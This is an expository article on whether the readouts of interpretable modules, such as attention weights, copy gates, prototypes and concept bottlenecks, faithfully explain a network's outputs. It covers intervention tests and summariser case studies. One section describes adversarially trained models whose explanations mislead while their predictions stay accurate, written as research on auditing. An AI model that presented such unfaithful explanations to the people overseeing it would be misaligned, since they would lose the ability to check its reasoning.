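# How far built-in interpretable modules can be trusted: testing attention, copy gates, prototypes and concept layers

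## What a built-in interpretable module is and what is claimed for it

A built-in interpretable module is a part of a neural network whose values people can read as an explanation of the network's output. A neural network computes its output through a long series of numerical operations, and training adjusts their parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A doctor who inspected these parameters one by one would learn almost nothing about why the network graded a knee x-ray as severe arthritis. Some designers therefore give the network one part that people can read, such as a set of weights over the words of a sentence or a short list of scores for named clinical signs. The values this part shows to people are its readout.

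Researchers call a network of this kind "inherently" or "intrinsically" interpretable, in contrast to one explained after training with a separate ("post-hoc") method. People who use the label usually mean that the readout shows how the network reached its output. This can be false, because the legible part is often a tiny fraction of the network and can show sensible values while the rest computes something else.

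### Encoder, module, predictor

Most of these designs share a layout. An encoder turns the input into hidden states, which are vectors of numbers that each stand for one part of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image. The interpretable module turns the hidden states into a readout, and a predictor computes the output from the readout. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, write this down for image classifiers as three functions applied in turn:

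$$z = f(x), \qquad p = g(z), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_i \, h(p)_i$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the module and $p$ the readout. The predictor $h$ scores every class, and the highest-scoring class is the answer.

Attention weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set how much each hidden state contributes to a weighted sum. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used them to translate English into French. For the $i$-th word of the translation, their model computes

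$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state for the $j$-th English word and $e_{ij}$ is a raw score for how well that position matches the word about to come out. Exponentiating and dividing by the total turns the raw scores into weights. The sum $c_i$ then goes to the part of the model that picks the French word. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the model has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the choice depends on the noun. The weights for "l'" in their example covered both "the" and "man", which is roughly what a person would have pointed to.

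A copy gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight a model gives to copying a word from the input versus generating one from a fixed vocabulary. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) added one to a system that summarises news. One test article reported that Muhammadu Buhari had won Nigeria's presidency. A model without the gate didn't have his name in its vocabulary and wrote a placeholder for unknown words, whereas the model with the gate could copy the name from the article.

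A prototype is a stored vector that the network compares with new inputs. People see it as a patch of a training image. In the bird classifier from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to a stored clay-colored sparrow head and 1.447 for similarity to a Brewer's sparrow head. The classifier picks the species using a weighted sum of such scores. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the resulting explanation in everyday words: this is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of known clay-colored sparrows.

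In a concept bottleneck, the readout is a layer of scores for named concepts, and the model is meant to predict its output from those scores. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one on knee x-rays. It scores ten clinical signs, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then computes the severity of the arthritis from those scores.

A rationale is a piece of the input that one component selects and a second component uses to predict. Given a phone review, the selector might keep only "the battery died within a week", and the predictor would have to guess the rating from those words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) says the selected text should be short and coherent, yet sufficient for the same prediction. It calls the predictor the "encoder". *CREST* (2023) sets out the steps in the same order as the other designs: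 an encoder produces hidden states, an "explainer" uses them to mark each word with a zero or a one, and the predictor receives only the words marked with a one, not the hidden states.

### The case for building the explanation in

Later writers on both sides cite the argument of Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She describes an explanation in this field as usually a second, simpler model that imitates most of the first model's behaviour. The imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect one would be the original model in readable form and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and the user does not know which ones. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and in Rudin's view a user who cannot tell the correct explanations from the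 incorrect ones can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

A second model can reproduce the outputs of a first and still misdescribe how the first calculates them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data she has worked with, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule that a person is "predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin also criticizes saliency maps, which show the image regions that matter most to a classifier. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog, so neither explains why the classifier labels the dog a husky.

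Her alternative is to constrain the form of the model so that it provides its own explanation, one that is faithful to what it computes. The clearest example in her paper is a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and number of prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts that draws on more than 130 factors. The rule list is a faithful explanation because the rules a person reads are the whole model.

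Rudin then extends the argument to images, where no one has a classifier as simple as three rules. Her example is the prototype network of Chen and colleagues (she is one of them), which adds a prototype layer to the end of an ordinary image network. She writes that the explanations "are the actual computations of the model". Chen and colleagues likewise say that their network uses its explanations during classification and that they are not constructed afterwards. This is true of the last stages, but a prototype network, unlike a rule list, is readable only from the similarity scores onward. Most of the later dispute is about whether Rudin's argument still holds for a model that is only partly readable.

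The claim for concept bottlenecks is slightly different. Koh and colleagues write that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", that is, through the concept readout. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) concludes that, since all information passes through the concepts, they should explain the prediction well. This conclusion also requires that a score labelled "bone spur" contain information about bone spurs and nothing else.

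Holders of this view also argue that a model can be legible without losing much accuracy, and the evidence for that is fairly good. On the x-rays, the concept bottleneck that Koh and colleagues trained in one piece had a typical error of 0.418 on the severity scale, against 0.441 for a standard network. On a task with 200 bird species, it misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the standard network. (Bottlenecks whose two halves were trained separately did worse on the birds, at about 24%.) The newest paper to make this case, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), reports that an 8-billion-parameter language model with a built-in concept module came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times more computation in training. The paper comes from the company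 Guide Labs, which was measuring its own product.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They mention systems in which an extra component is trained on human-written justifications to write its own in prose. Such a component will tend to produce text that sounds right, but its training doesn't require the text to reflect the computation that produced the answer.

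A readout can also be faithful and still look wrong. Rudin cites a network that read x-rays and turned out to be picking up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which identifies the type of x-ray machine. A readout that highlighted this word would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would accurately show what the network was using, which the hospital needed to know.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A judge given only the prediction knows that its basis is unknown, and can discount it or ask for more. But suppose the explanation lists two recent convictions and a missed court date, when the prediction rests mostly on the defendant's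 postcode. The judge now has what looks like a legitimate reason, has no cause to look further, and may repeat the reason in a decision with legal consequences. Expertise offers little protection against this. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2019) in which even experts placed too much trust in explanations that came with no guarantee of faithfulness.

Checking whether readouts look sensible therefore tests only their plausibility. To establish their faithfulness, researchers have to intervene on the model and observe the result.

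### Intervention

The most direct test is an intervention, which means setting a value inside the model by hand and observing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Koh and colleagues introduce it with the example of a radiologist who realises that what the model scored as a bone spur is an artefact of the image. She lowers the bone-spur score, the predictor recomputes, and the severity grade should fall. If it does, she has grounds for saying that the model would have predicted a milder grade had the bone-spur score been low.

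The predictor usually works from raw scores on an open-ended scale, so "no bone spur" does not correspond to any obvious number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to set "absent" to the 5th percentile of the model's scores across the data and "present" to the 95th.

Intervening on a readout can reveal that it has no effect on the model's output. Koh and colleagues contrast the bottleneck with a network that outputs concepts and a diagnosis side by side from the same hidden states. Such a network may identify bone spurs very accurately, yet editing the bone-spur score changes nothing, because the diagnosis is not computed from the score. In an intermediate design, the predictor receives both the concepts and the original image. An edit then has some effect, but the predictor can still get the old information about the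 bone spur from the image. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) predicts more generally that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less when someone corrects or corrupts them. It also warns against reading too much into a strong response, since a bottleneck with more capacity could respond more strongly for that reason alone.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs give the idea a numerical form. From the readout alone, one computes the change $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ that an edit should cause in the model's score for an output word. One then runs the model with the edit in place, measures the actual change $\Delta\ell$, and asks whether

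$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$ chosen beforehand. They add a condition on the edit itself, which has to stay within the range of values that training prepared the model for. Otherwise the output may reflect only how the model behaves in unfamiliar territory.

An intervention of this kind has two limits. First, it reveals cause and effect only within the model, not in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which can be a good predictor of arthritis without causing it. Editing the swelling score may rightly change the grade, even if reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not change the arthritis. Second, it can't show that a score is correctly named. In an example from the Guide Labs paper, a score labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The score passes because every edit to it has exactly the predicted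 effect, even though the label is wrong.

### What stays opaque

The main difficulty with built-in modules is that designers usually constrain only part of the network. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, make this a central objection to the whole approach. They contrast decision trees, which are constrained throughout, with networks that use attention or prototypes, where the remaining layers are ordinary black boxes.

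Built-in modules are often hard to interpret because of what happens to the input before it reaches them. In the attention formula, $\alpha_{ij}$ is exactly the share that hidden state $h_j$ has in the sum. People tend to read it as the importance of the $j$-th word, which is a further claim. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates the two, treating the weights as evidence and "weight means importance of the word" as a hypothesis about how to interpret that evidence. The hypothesis is shaky because the encoder mixes the words before the weights apply to them. Bahdanau and colleagues noted in 2014 that each of their hidden states contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the area around one word. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) makes the same point about text classifiers, where a weight belongs to a word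 in its context and not to the word alone.

The mixing can go far enough to drain the weights of meaning. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) found that a common type of encoder, the LSTM, which goes through a text word by word, tends to produce very similar hidden states at every position. Take the extreme case in which they are all equal to one vector $h$. Since the weights sum to one,

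$$\sum_j \alpha_j h_j = h \sum_j \alpha_j = h$$

and the predictor receives the same vector whatever the weights are. A heat map could then pick out "dreadful" or "the" in a film review, and the output would be identical.

Something similar is true of prototypes. The score of 3.954 for the sparrow's head measures how close two vectors are in the encoder's learned space. During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that the picture on the screen matches the stored vector. But the picture and score don't show whether the two patches are close because of colour, outline or something no birder would notice, so a person who sees two similar heads supplies the reason.

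Opaque computation can also come after the module. The two concept bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues differ in this respect. For birds, a single linear layer connects 112 attributes to the species, so anyone can read off how much each attribute counts. For x-rays, the ten clinical scores go into a small three-layer network. The radiologist can read the scores, but to find out how the model combines them, she has to edit them and see how the output changes.

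In some models, information can also bypass the module. In See and colleagues' summariser, each generated word depends on the decoder's own state as well as the attention sum, so the attention weights never cover everything that shaped the word. Guide Labs deliberately built a bypass into its language model, because no fixed list of concepts could capture everything a language model needs. Part of each prediction therefore comes from a remainder that isn't tied to named concepts, and the company's definition of an interpretable model requires developers to report how large that part is.

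The interpretable part of a model can be very small. The copy gate adds 1,153 parameters to a network of 21,499,600, or about one in 18,600. Guide Labs' concept module makes up 4% of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the company expects the share to drop below 1% in the largest models. The biomedical framework of 2022 proposes this ratio, the parameters in the attention layer over those in the whole model, as a measure of "explanatory potential". The measure is crude, because a layer of ten numbers through which every x-ray must pass constrains a model far more than its size suggests. Still, the ratio gives a fair idea of how much computation the readout leaves undescribed.

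Guide Labs accepts the point about scope and claims only that certain questions about the model's outputs have reliable answers, not that people can understand the entire model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that, in practice, somebody has to verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". They wrote guidelines for doing so, while Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed other ways of designing models.

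### Adversarial variation of the readout, the input and the trained model

An ordinary intervention tests whether an effect implied by the explanation occurs. In adversarial variation, the tester searches for a change that alters the explanation but not the model's prediction, or the reverse. Researchers have varied the readout, the input and the trained model, and a failure means something different in each case.

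To vary the readout, the tester replaces the module's values while keeping the trained model and the input fixed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, did this with attention weights. For a negative film review, they found a quite different set of weights that left the prediction practically unchanged. They argue that if two sets of weights lead to the same output, there is no reason to prefer the one the model produced.

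Varying the input means altering the text or image slightly and comparing the explanations before and after. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the underlying assumption that a model treats similar inputs with similar outputs in a similar way, so the explanations should be similar too. If two nearly identical inputs get the same prediction but conflicting explanations, that counts against the method, but consistent explanations can't prove it faithful because there are far too many possible inputs to check.

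Varying the trained model, the most drastic option, means training or modifying a network so that its predictions stay accurate while its explanations become useless or misleading. Baniecki and Biecek produced a bird classifier with 85% accuracy whose prototypes are pictures of cars. An explanation can therefore be meaningless even when the predictions are accurate and the module works as designed. Their example does not show that ordinary training leads to such models, and they assume an attacker with full access to the data and the network. A hospital that trained its own classifier has less reason to worry about this than one that bought a finished model.

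## Checking a copy gate against what the model writes

A copy gate is easier to check than most readouts because anyone can compare a summary with its source article. If a gate value means that the model composed a phrase itself, the phrase should not be in the article. Several groups have examined the gate in See and colleagues' summariser, which is called a pointer-generator network.

### Two sets of probabilities and one number

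For every word of the summary, the pointer-generator computes two sets of probabilities. The vocabulary branch, $P_{\text{vocab}}$, covers a fixed list of 50,000 words. The copy branch, $P_{\text{copy}}$, covers the words of the article and reuses the attention weights, so the copy probability of "Nigeria" is the sum of the weights on every place where the article has "Nigeria". The gate, $p_{\text{gen}}$, mixes the two:

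$$P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\, P_{\text{copy}}(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

A value near 1 gives nearly all the weight to the vocabulary, and a value near 0 gives it to the article. The network computes the gate as

$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_h^\top h^*_t + w_s^\top s_t + w_x^\top x_t + b)$$

Here $h^*_t$ is the attention-weighted sum of the article's hidden states, $s_t$ is the state of the decoder (the part that writes the summary), and $x_t$ is the vector for the previous word. The model learns the weight vectors and the constant $b$ during training, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the word $w$, so the gate has a single value at each position in the summary, whichever word the model writes there.

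This number sets the mix of probabilities from the copying and vocabulary branches, so both can contribute to the same word. See and colleagues wanted the mixture because the vocabulary branch helps to join copied fragments grammatically. People naturally read the number as a label, "copied" or "composed". That label would have been literally true in some earlier summarisers, which copied only names and unknown words and did not mix the two sets of probabilities. See and colleagues call the number a "soft switch" and offer its average as a measure of how abstractive the model is, meaning how far it uses its own wording. In their sample summaries they shade each word green according to its gate value.

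### When both branches favour the same word

Suppose an article contains the phrase "ready to sign a new contract", and the summary has got as far as "sign a new". The copy branch gives "contract" a probability of 0.8, because the attention is on that word. The vocabulary branch also gives it 0.8, because it is the obvious way to continue. Then

$$P(\text{contract}) = p_{\text{gen}} \times 0.8 + (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) \times 0.8 = 0.8$$

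for every value of the gate. At 0.05 a reader would call the word copied and at 0.95 composed, yet its probability is the same. The gate explains nothing about why "contract" came out.

More generally, the effect of the gate on a word is the difference between the branches:

$$\frac{\partial P(w)}{\partial p_{\text{gen}}} = P_{\text{vocab}}(w) - P_{\text{copy}}(w)$$

When this difference is large, the gate does help explain the model's output. "Muhammadu" was not in the vocabulary, so its probability was $(1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,P_{\text{copy}}(w)$, and the model could not have written the name with a gate of 1.

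Training does not determine the gate's value when both branches give a word the same probability. No one labels words as copied or composed. The network learns by lowering $-\log P(w)$ for each word of a human-written summary, and when the branches agree, the derivative of this loss with respect to the gate is zero. The gate's value at that position therefore depends on weights the network learned from other positions.

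The share of a word's probability that came from each branch depends on both the gate and the probability each branch gives the word. If the gate is 0.9 and the word has a probability of 0.05 in the vocabulary branch and 0.9 in the copy branch, the vocabulary branch contributes 0.045 and the copy branch 0.09. Two thirds of the word's probability then came from copying, although a reader looking at the gate would call the position 90% composed. Computing the vocabulary branch's share, $p_{\text{gen}} P_{\text{vocab}}(w) / P(w)$, requires recording both branches.

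### Gate values in real summaries

In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) recorded the gate and both branches for every word of the summaries that two pointer-generators wrote. Both models are now outdated as summarisers. See and colleagues had released one, trained on CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences. Wilber and colleagues trained the other on XSum, where the summary is the article's first sentence, which is hard to assemble by copying from the rest of the article.

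The mean gate was 0.204 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.828 on XSum. These values roughly match how each model behaved. The CNN/DailyMail model mostly copied. See and colleagues found that 35% of its sentences were whole sentences from the article, compared with 1.3% in human-written summaries. The XSum model copied little apart from names and parts of quotations.

See and colleagues reported that even the gate's average value fell from about 0.53 at the end of training to 0.17 in use. They think this happens because the model is given the preceding words of the human-written summary during training, but only its own preceding words in use. A gate average from a training log is therefore poor evidence of how the gate behaves in a deployed model.

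At the level of single words, the gate can also label a token as the model's own when it completes a passage from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, the punctuation that ends a sentence came almost entirely through the vocabulary branch. The mean gate there was 0.915, and 92.1% of all positions with a gate above 0.95 held such punctuation. Yet Wilber and colleagues found that 52% of the five-word sequences ending in this punctuation (counting the mark as a word) were already in the article, compared with 12% in human-written summaries. Someone reading the shaded summary would miss this copying and conclude that the model composes its sentence endings.

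Some of the other 48% are real decisions. The model often copies the first part of a sentence and ends it early, and a high gate at that full stop marks where it departed from the article. But the gate is about as high when the model stops where the article's sentence ends.

Wilber and colleagues also tried to predict the gate from outside information. The part of speech of the current word alone explained 59% of the gate's variance on CNN/DailyMail, but only 23% on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, full stops pushed the gate towards generating by far the most, followed by commas and colons, while currency signs, interjections and names pushed it towards copying. This doesn't by itself count against the gate, since a summariser should copy names and amounts of money. But a person could guess much of the CNN/DailyMail shading from grammar alone, without seeing the article, so sensible-looking shading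 is weak evidence in the gate's favour.

A different reading fits somewhat better: the gate tends to favor whichever branch is more certain, so it reflects confidence rather than where the wording comes from. See and colleagues had written that the gate is highest "at times of uncertainty", such as the start of a sentence. Wilber and colleagues measured each branch's uncertainty by its entropy, which is high when the branch spreads its probability over many words. On CNN/DailyMail, the gate had a correlation of −0.47 with the entropy of the vocabulary branch and 0.12 with that of the copy branch. On XSum, the correlations were −0.55 and 0.54. However, the two entropies together explained only 27% of the variance in the gate on CNN/DailyMail and 48% on XSum.

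### Forcing the gate open

The measurements so far are correlations. For an intervention, Wilber and colleagues raised the minimum of the gate while the CNN/DailyMail model was writing, much as Jain and Wallace had replaced attention weights in a trained classifier. They chose a floor $p_{\min}$ and rescaled every gate value to lie above it:

$$p^*_{\text{gen}} = p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\, p_{\text{gen}}$$

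At $p_{\min} = 0$ nothing changes, and at $p_{\min} = 1$ the copy branch is off. If a high gate value meant new wording, the summaries should have shared steadily less wording with the article as $p_{\min}$ rose.

One of the articles was about the footballer Raheem Sterling. With no floor, the summary opened with "raheem sterling has admitted he is not ready to sign a new contract", which is the article's first sentence cut short. That sentence and the next, also copied from the article, stayed the same with floors of 0.25 and 0.5. At a floor of 0.5, the summary was still a string of copied passages. But a gate that averages 0.204 without a floor would average about 0.6 with this one if the underlying values did not change, and a reader would conclude that the model had composed most of the text.

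At a floor of 0.75, some wording changed. "Contract" became "deal", and Sterling became "the 20-year-old". The summary also put his goal count at six in one sentence and three in the next. With the copy branch off, the summary opened with a match between Manchester United and Manchester City that the article never mentions, gave Sterling's age as 19, and closed with an invitation to click for more football news. The results were similar for an article about a disused speed camera. At a floor of 0.75, the summary still began with a passage from the article, and at 1 it read "warning: graphic content" followed by two identical, nearly nonsensical sentences.

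The model can still copy sentences at a floor of 0.5, because half of the weight is enough for the copy branch to determine the next word when it puts nearly all its probability on one word and the vocabulary branch spreads its own over many. The vocabulary branch can also reproduce the article by itself, because it receives $h^*_t$, the blend of the article's hidden states. Since the copied sentences disappeared once the copy branch was off, that branch was probably their main source. Wilber and colleagues conclude that a high gate gives the model only the "option" of writing something new, and that it rarely does so.

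The evidence for this part comes from sample summaries of a few randomly chosen articles, not counts over the test set. The collapse at a floor of 1 also needs careful interpretation, because the model had never used the vocabulary branch alone in training. Some of the invented football news may be due to that unfamiliar setting rather than to limits on what the model could have learned.

Boutkan, Rau and colleagues (2019), in *Point-less*, had already changed the training. In a random fifth of cases they set the gate to 1 for the whole summary, so that the network had to learn to write without copying. This did not make the finished model write more new phrases. Adding a penalty on copying to the training objective worked better. The model then produced significantly more new phrases and sentences, though its summaries overlapped slightly less with the human-written ones. Training the gate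 to copy less can therefore change the text.

A small change in the average gate value can also come with a large change in the text. In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) kept the gate's formula but changed how the summariser scores the several candidate summaries it keeps as it writes, penalising those whose average gate fell below 0.4. On 500 articles, the mean gate rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, but on the full test set, the share of 25-word sequences copied straight from the article fell from 28.72% to 3.93%. They suspect that an occasional high value is enough to interrupt a run of copying and let the attention jump elsewhere in the article. If they are right, the average doesn't reveal the few positions that matter.

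The new wording in the summaries was not always correct. One article reported that photographs of abused detainees would not become public right away, but its summary said they "may have been made public right away".

A low gate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, found that pointer-generators come to copy most of the time and still get facts wrong. They trace these errors to faulty jumps of attention between parts of an article. In an example from See and colleagues' paper, Buhari had promised to fight corruption in Nigeria and to curb violence in the northeast. The pointer-generator combined the two and had him fighting corruption in the northeast, a claim that isn't in the article even though the words come from it.

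The gate shows the exact mixing weight at one position. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0, the next word must appear in the article, since the copy branch can produce nothing else. A value of 1 does not mean the word is absent from the article, because nearly every common word in the article is also in the vocabulary. To find out whether a phrase is new, one has to search the article for it.

### Copy-Paste Language Models

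Pointers largely fell out of use when the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, replaced older networks. A Transformer contains many attention heads that can already retrieve any earlier word, so a separate copying device seemed redundant. In October 2026, Godey and Artzi revived the idea in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, using models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They aimed to improve training, not to make the models easier to explain, and they report lower prediction error at every size they tried.

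In their design, the main body of the network (the backbone) computes a hidden state for each position. The usual output layer turns it into probabilities $p_{\text{LM}}$ for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A second output layer, the copy-paste head, compares the hidden state with those of earlier positions and gives probabilities $p_{\text{CP}}$ to the tokens found there. Two numbers set the balance. The usual layer also assigns a probability $c$ to a special copy token, which never appears in the text and serves only to open the copy route. The copy-paste head then assigns a probability $s$ to a "sink", an extra target that stands for "nothing here is worth copying" and returns its share of the weight to the usual layer. The result is

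$$\lambda = c\,(1 - s), \qquad p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{CP}}(v)$$

A high $\lambda$ means copying, as a low $p_{\text{gen}}$ does. Godey and Artzi write that the gate and sink probabilities "expose the decision to copy", and use these probabilities to describe how their models behave. They do not test whether the gate is a faithful explanation, but several of their experiments are relevant to that question.

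The first mistake is to read $c$ alone, which overstates copying because it ignores the share taken by the sink. In the 135-million-parameter model, $c$ averaged 0.210 and the sink took 0.567 on average, so $\lambda$ was about 0.091 (using the product of the averages, $0.210 \times (1 - 0.567)$).

That is low for text as repetitive as the training data, in which about 60% of tokens have already occurred within the preceding 4,000 or so. Even if all of the gate's weight fell on those repeated tokens, $\lambda$ would average only about 0.15 on them, and the usual layer would supply the rest. This bound is rough because the small model sees only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Many repeats are words like "the", which nobody would call copied, but a token with a low $\lambda$ is not necessarily new to the text.

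In an appendix, Godey and Artzi vary the training and report both the gate and the loss, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

| Model | Mean $c$ | Mean $s$ | $\lambda$ | Loss compared with the same model without a copy-paste head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paste model | 0.210 | 0.567 | 0.091 | 0.031 lower per token |
| Copy-paste head not allowed to shape the backbone | 0.046 | 0.224 | 0.036 | 0.008 lower per token |
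| Model that reads single bytes | 0.339 | 0.683 | 0.11 | 0.001 higher per byte |

The first two models process the same validation text, yet the first model's gate is two and a half times as high as the second's. In the second model, the copy-paste head received hidden states that training had shaped only for the usual layer, and the model mostly stopped using the head. The level of the gate therefore depends on how useful the head has become, as well as on the repetitions in the text.

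The byte-level model is a real case similar to the example with 0.8 in both branches. It predicts one byte at a time (roughly a letter in English text) from a vocabulary of 257 entries. Its gate stayed open throughout training, at about the same level as in the first model, yet it predicted no better than a model with no copy-paste head. Godey and Artzi attribute this to the usual layer being able to predict repeated bytes just as well. An active gate therefore does not prove that copying helped. However, the comparison is between two separately trained models, so we cannot tell from it how closing the gate would affect the model that has one.

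A copy head can also improve predictions where its mixing weight $c$ is low. Godey and Artzi sorted tokens by $c$ and found that the copy-paste models predicted better than ordinary ones even where $c$ was close to 0. They attribute this to the backbone being better trained with the copy head, an effect that can't be seen from the current value of $c$.

The paper also contains a formula that could help with checking a gate, although its purpose there is to save computation. Suppose the model always writes the most probable token, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two highest probabilities in the usual layer. Copying can add at most $\lambda$ to any token, and $\lambda$ is never larger than $c$. So if

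$$(1 - c)(p_1 - p_2) \ge c$$

the usual layer's first choice wins whatever the copy-paste head contains. With $c = 0.2$, a lead of 0.25 is enough. An auditor could use this to list the positions where the copy branch could not have changed the output, however the gate was shaded on the screen.

### Induction heads as a second copying route

A Transformer can also copy inside the backbone, before either output layer runs. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Raheem Sterling" has appeared once, the head makes "Sterling" more likely the next time "Raheem" appears.

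Godey and Artzi counted the induction heads in their 1.7-billion-parameter models with a probe from Olsson and colleagues (2022). They fed in a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so the models could predict the second half only by copying. They then measured how strongly each attention head attended from each token in the second half to the token that had followed its first occurrence. Heads with an average above 0.3 counted as induction heads. At a total length of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the copy-paste models had 4, out of 768 attention heads. The copy-paste models with full attention also predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. Godey and Artzi conclude that the copy-paste head does work that the backbone would otherwise do.

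The copy-paste head may not take over all of the copying. The four remaining heads feed the hidden state that the usual layer predicts from, so the backbone may copy a token by that route while $\lambda$ is low. This is an inference, not a finding of the paper. Ordinary models copy without a copy-paste head, so the route exists. But the four heads may do little, or they may mainly help the copy-paste head find the right position, in which case $\lambda$ would reflect their contribution. The threshold of 0.3 also leaves out any head that copies more weakly.

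To separate these possibilities, one could set $\lambda$ to 0 in a trained copy-paste model, run the same probe, and see how much of the repeated half the model still predicts. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the edit would put the model in conditions it wasn't trained for, but a success would show that the model can copy with its gate closed. Godey and Artzi have published their trained models, so others could run this test.

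## Checking attention weights by replacing them

A copy gate has no effect on a word's probability when both of its branches give the word the same probability. Attention weights can be irrelevant in the same way, but they mix one hidden state per word of the text instead of two branches. If all the states lead the predictor to the same answer, the weights can take almost any values without changing that answer. To see how often this happens, researchers replace the weights in a trained model and measure how much the output changes.

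### Two distances and a worked example

The total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two outputs are:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

Here $\hat{y}_{1i}$ is the probability of class $i$ in the first output. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and with two classes it equals the change in either class's probability.

For two sets of attention weights, researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set with the average $\bar\alpha$ of the two:

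$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha), \qquad \text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{\beta_j}$$

It ranges from 0, when the two sets of weights are identical, to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when they fall on entirely different words.

Suppose a classifier reads a two-word film review and has one hidden state for each word. Taken alone, the first state would give a logit of 2.0 and the second a logit of 1.9. (A logit is the raw score that the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability.) With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the classifier computes

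$$z = 0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.1 \times 1.9 = 1.99, \qquad \sigma(1.99) = 0.880$$

Swapping the weights gives a logit of 1.91 and a 0.871 probability of a positive review. The TVD between the two predictions is about 0.009, too small to notice, but the JSD between the weights is 0.37, more than half of the maximum. A reader of the two heat maps would name different words as the reason for the same prediction.

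If the second state had contributed −1.9 instead, the same swap would have moved the probability from 0.83 to 0.18. The two cases differ only in their hidden states.

### How mixing makes the states alike

The hidden states at two words of a real review can carry the same evidence, even though the words themselves rarely do, because an LSTM updates one running vector as it reads. A BiLSTM reads in both directions and joins the two vectors at each word. When it reads "what a waste of time", the forward pass carries some information about "waste" to "of" and "time", and the backward pass carries some to "a" and "what". Training rewards only a correct final answer, so it doesn't penalize the network for spreading the evidence over every position.

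This also breaks the link between a word and its weight. Write $c_j$ for the logit that hidden state $j$ would give alone. With the weights held fixed, the effect of word $x_t$ on the logit $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_j \alpha_j \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_t}$$

If the encoder processes each word separately, only the term with $j = t$ remains, and the word's attention weight scales its whole effect. In a BiLSTM, the word acts through every hidden state it influences, so "waste" could have a weight of zero and still determine the prediction.

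### The search for alternative weights

Jain and Wallace mostly tested BiLSTMs with a single attention layer. For comparison, they also tested an "averaging" encoder that processes each word separately. Seven tasks were two-way classifications, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge note belongs to a patient with diabetes. The others were answering questions about news articles and short stories, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

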